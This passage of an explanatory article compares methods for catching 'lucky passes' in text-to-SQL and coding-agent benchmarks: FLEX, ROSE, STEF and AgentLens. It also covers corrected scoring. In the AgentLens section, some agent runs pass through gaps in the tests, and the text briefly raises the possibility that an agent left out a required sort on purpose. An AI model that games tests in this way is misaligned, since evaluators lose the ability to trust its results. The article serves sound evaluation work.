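|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 79% | 83% | 62.00 |
| FLEX | 88% | 99% | 87.04 |
| FLEX, with outputs always shown | 82% | 99% | 81.08 |
| FLEX, without the reference | 72% | 56% | 29.36 |

Only the first column of percentages concerns passes. The experts rejected 21 of the 100 queries whose outputs matched. FLEX cut the grading errors in that group from 21 to 12, and cut them from 17 to 1 among queries whose outputs did not match. Most of the gain in kappa therefore came from accepting correct queries that output matching had failed, so a reviewer of suspected lucky passes should expect a smaller improvement than the overall gain suggests.

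Showing the model two identical outputs raised its errors on passes from 12 to 18. The match probably makes a faulty query look right. Human reviewers might also make fewer errors if they read the code before seeing that it passed.

The experts made mistakes too. They rejected one query for using `COUNT(*)` where the reference counted a column that can contain missing values. But both queries select only rows in which that column equals 00D4, which excludes missing values, so the counts always agree. FLEX accepted the query, and the paper counts that acceptance as an error.

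FLEX isn't well suited to catching missing sorts. Its instructions for matching outputs mention wrong filters, missing values and ties, but not missing sorts, and its instructions for differing outputs tell the model to ignore row order. If a reviewer shuffles the players table and uses a comparator that checks order, the unsorted query fails and FLEX applies the instructions for differing outputs. Because only the row order differs, the model may well change the fail back to a pass. A reviewer who wants to combine shuffling with FLEX should change the row-order instruction for tasks that require a particular order.

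### ROSE

ROSE, by Pei and colleagues, has a language model play two roles in turn. Without seeing the reference, the Prover decides whether a query answers the question. If the Prover accepts the query, the Refuter uses the reference to look for reasons to overturn that decision. The Refuter can also report that the question is ambiguous or that the reference is wrong.

The test set contains 585 queries for Spider and BIRD. Two experts judged each query, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. With OpenAI's o3 model, an older model, the results were as follows:

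| Method | Agreement with the experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 55.90% | 25.56 |
| FLEX | 78.97% | 56.70 |
| ROSE without the Refuter | 85.47% | 60.74 |
| ROSE | 91.79% | 80.43 |

ROSE's kappa of 80.43 can't be compared with the 87.04 FLEX had on its own test set, because the queries, experts and judging model all differ. On the test set used here, FLEX had a kappa of only 56.70. ROSE's kappa also depends heavily on the model behind it, falling to 69.68 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.49 with DeepSeek-R1. Since the researchers left out every query on which the experts disagreed, the set probably contains few borderline cases.

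When the outputs match, as they do in a suspected lucky pass, ROSE skips the Prover and runs only the Refuter, which compares the two queries without their outputs. Its instructions are to uphold the pass unless the query being graded breaks an explicit requirement. A requested ranking should count as one, but the same instructions list differences in "projection/order/alias" as harmless. "Order" there probably means column order, though a language model could take it to mean row order.

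The instructions are better on the other order problems. A grader following them rejects a query that sorts salaries in ascending order when the question asks for the highest-paid employee. The grader also treats a MAX query and a sort with LIMIT 1 as equally good unless the benchmark's hint specifies MAX.

Pei and colleagues examined all 29 BIRD queries on which ROSE and the experts disagreed. ROSE rejected 26 that the experts accepted, and accepted 3 that they rejected. In 15 of the 29, the query gave the right answer on the current data but could go wrong on other data. For example, one question asked how many accounts in a branch had running contracts, and the query counted loans. That count is right only if no account has more than one running loan.

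The paper counts these 15 cases against ROSE, but ROSE's verdict was better for code that will run again. The experts had in effect applied the one-off standard, while the experts in the FLEX study rejected queries for faults of this kind. Whether a higher kappa means that a method is better at finding lucky passes therefore depends on which standard the experts used.

Neither paper reports how often its method fails to detect a missing sort. An auditor can measure this by removing the ORDER BY from reference queries that need it and submitting the altered queries for review. The auditor should also submit correct queries that use MAX, to see whether the method rejects them.

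### Sorting that nobody requested

A reviewer looking for missing sorts may also find extra ones. If the task is to list each team's total score in any order, a query that puts the highest total first is still correct.

Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, built this tolerance into STEF, an evaluator for systems already in use. These systems constantly receive new questions that have no reference queries, so STEF gives a language model only the question, a reworded version of it, the system's query and some local rules. It doesn't run the query.

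STEF accepts an unrequested ORDER BY under three conditions:

- The question doesn't ask for an order, for example with "ranked by" or "top k".
- The query sorts by one of its totals or other aggregates, or by a column it groups on.
- Aggregates run from high to low, and grouping columns from low to high.

The paper's formula leaves out the third condition. The first condition alone is enough for a full list, because any order is acceptable when the task requests none. The other two may help spot a query based on a misreading of the question. An extra sort matters more when the query also has a LIMIT, because the sort then determines which rows the user sees. STEF also accepts an unrequested LIMIT of 1,000 or more. With 5,000 teams and a LIMIT of 1,000, the two rules together could let through a list that silently omits the 4,000 lowest.

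STEF is much weaker at detecting when a requested sort is missing. It extracts the columns, aggregates, filters and groups that a question asks for, but not the order, so only the language model's overall verdict can reflect a missing sort. The score is the sum of up to 5 points for filters and 5 for that verdict, converted to a scale of 100 and lowered if the model is unsure.

Suppose that a query for a ranking of teams has the right filters but no ORDER BY, and that the model is confident:

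| Overall verdict | Points | Score | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely correct | 5 + 3 | 80 | low-priority review |
| Potentially incorrect | 5 + 2 | 70 | human review |
| Incorrect | 5 + 0 | 50 | human review |

Even with the verdict "incorrect", the query scores 50, just above the range for immediate review. Arif and Singh report average scores of 82.1 to 91.3 for three systems, but no comparison with human judgments, so their results don't show how often STEF is right.

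### AgentLens

AgentLens, by Sahoo and colleagues, evaluates how an agent worked. They collected 2,614 runs in which eight models tried to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified. For each of 47 tasks, they merged several successful runs into a map of known ways to solve it, then compared every run with a map built from other runs.

A program first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The run then earns up to 100 points:

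| Signal | Maximum points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25 | how much of the closest known solution path the run contains |
| Coherence | 25 | progress from one kind of step to the next, without backtracking or blind retries |
| Stage completeness | 18 | whether every kind of step on that path occurs at least once |
| Workflow similarity | 12 | whether the kinds of step come in a similar sequence |
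| Structural alignment | 10 | whether the run takes the same steps in roughly the same order |
| Outcome | 10 | whether the patch passes the tests |

A passing run with fewer than 47 points is "Lucky", and one with 70 or more is "Ideal". Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were Lucky. The rate by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, both of which are now old. Ten tasks account for 63.1% of the Lucky runs.

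The 10.7% figure depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. They took that cutoff from a pilot study, where it best separated passing from failing runs but applied to a different combination of signals.

More importantly, the 10.7% doesn't measure how often the code was wrong. The researchers sorted the 122 runs into five groups, and only one, with 41 runs (3.6% of all passes), consists of partial fixes that passed because of gaps in the tests. A program assigned runs to this group from signals such as low coverage, without establishing that the patches were wrong. Another 15 runs solved the task in an unusual but valid way.

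An invented example shows how little tidiness says about a missing sort. Two agents have to repair a function that ranks players, and the project's test uses the original players fixture. Without blind retries, coherence is the number of forward moves divided by the number of forward and backward moves:

| Agent | Steps | Coherence | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | explore, edit, test, explore, edit, test, explore, edit, test | 6/8 = 0.75 | sorts by score |
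| B | explore, edit, test | 2/2 = 1 | no sort |

Agent A tried its function on a few unsorted lists of its own, saw it fail twice and revised it each time. Agent B ran only the project's test, which passed because the players in the fixture were already in order. B's run looks so tidy because the test never failed, so B had no reason to revise its function.

A weak fixture can also distort the map of known solutions. Sahoo and colleagues build this map from passing runs, so if several of those runs passed without a sort, the map includes skipping the sort as a known way to solve the task. They warn that a high-scoring run may still contain an incorrect patch if the tests are incomplete.

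A reviewer who suspects cheating can still check the record of the run, which may show that the agent left out the sort on purpose. The code should get the same verdict whether or not the omission was deliberate.

### Reporting the original and corrected scores

Suppose a model passes 150 of a benchmark's 200 tasks. Reviewers read the code for all 150 passes and flag 12 where the task required a particular order but they found no valid sort. They then run those 12 on shuffled data.

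| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 |
| Original passes | 150 |
| Original score | 75.0% |
| Passes flagged after reading | 12 |
| Flagged passes that failed after reshuffling | 9 |
| Flagged passes that still passed | 3 |
| Corrected passes | 141 |
| Corrected score | 70.5% |

The score falls by 4.5 percentage points, or 6% of its original value. The reviewers reread the three remaining queries and accepted them, because these queries find the top row with MAX in subqueries the reviewers had overlooked. If the reviewers had been unable to decide, they should have given a range, from 69.0% if all three were wrong to 70.5% if all three were right.

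Publishing both scores lets readers compare the original score with older, uncorrected results. The report should also give the number of shuffles, the seeds and the comparator, and mention that the reviewers looked only at passes. If the old grader also rejected correct solutions, for example because of ties, the true score could be higher than 70.5%.

The nine failures are 6% of the 150 passes, but this is a minimum, because nobody re-ran the other 138. A tired reader can miss a sort by the wrong key or a running total that depends on the order of its input. To estimate how many lucky passes are left, the reviewers could draw 30 of the 138 at random, re-run them on shuffled data and have a second person read the code. If one of the 30 was lucky, the best estimate for all 138 would be 138/30, or between four and five. The corrected score would then be about 68%.

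A sample with no lucky passes would not rule out lucky passes among the 138. If 5 of the 138 were lucky, a random sample of 30 would miss all five 29% of the time.

Re-running stored code takes little effort, so it makes more sense to run all 138 on shuffled data and use the sample only for the second reading. That reading is still necessary because some wrong queries pass every shuffle.
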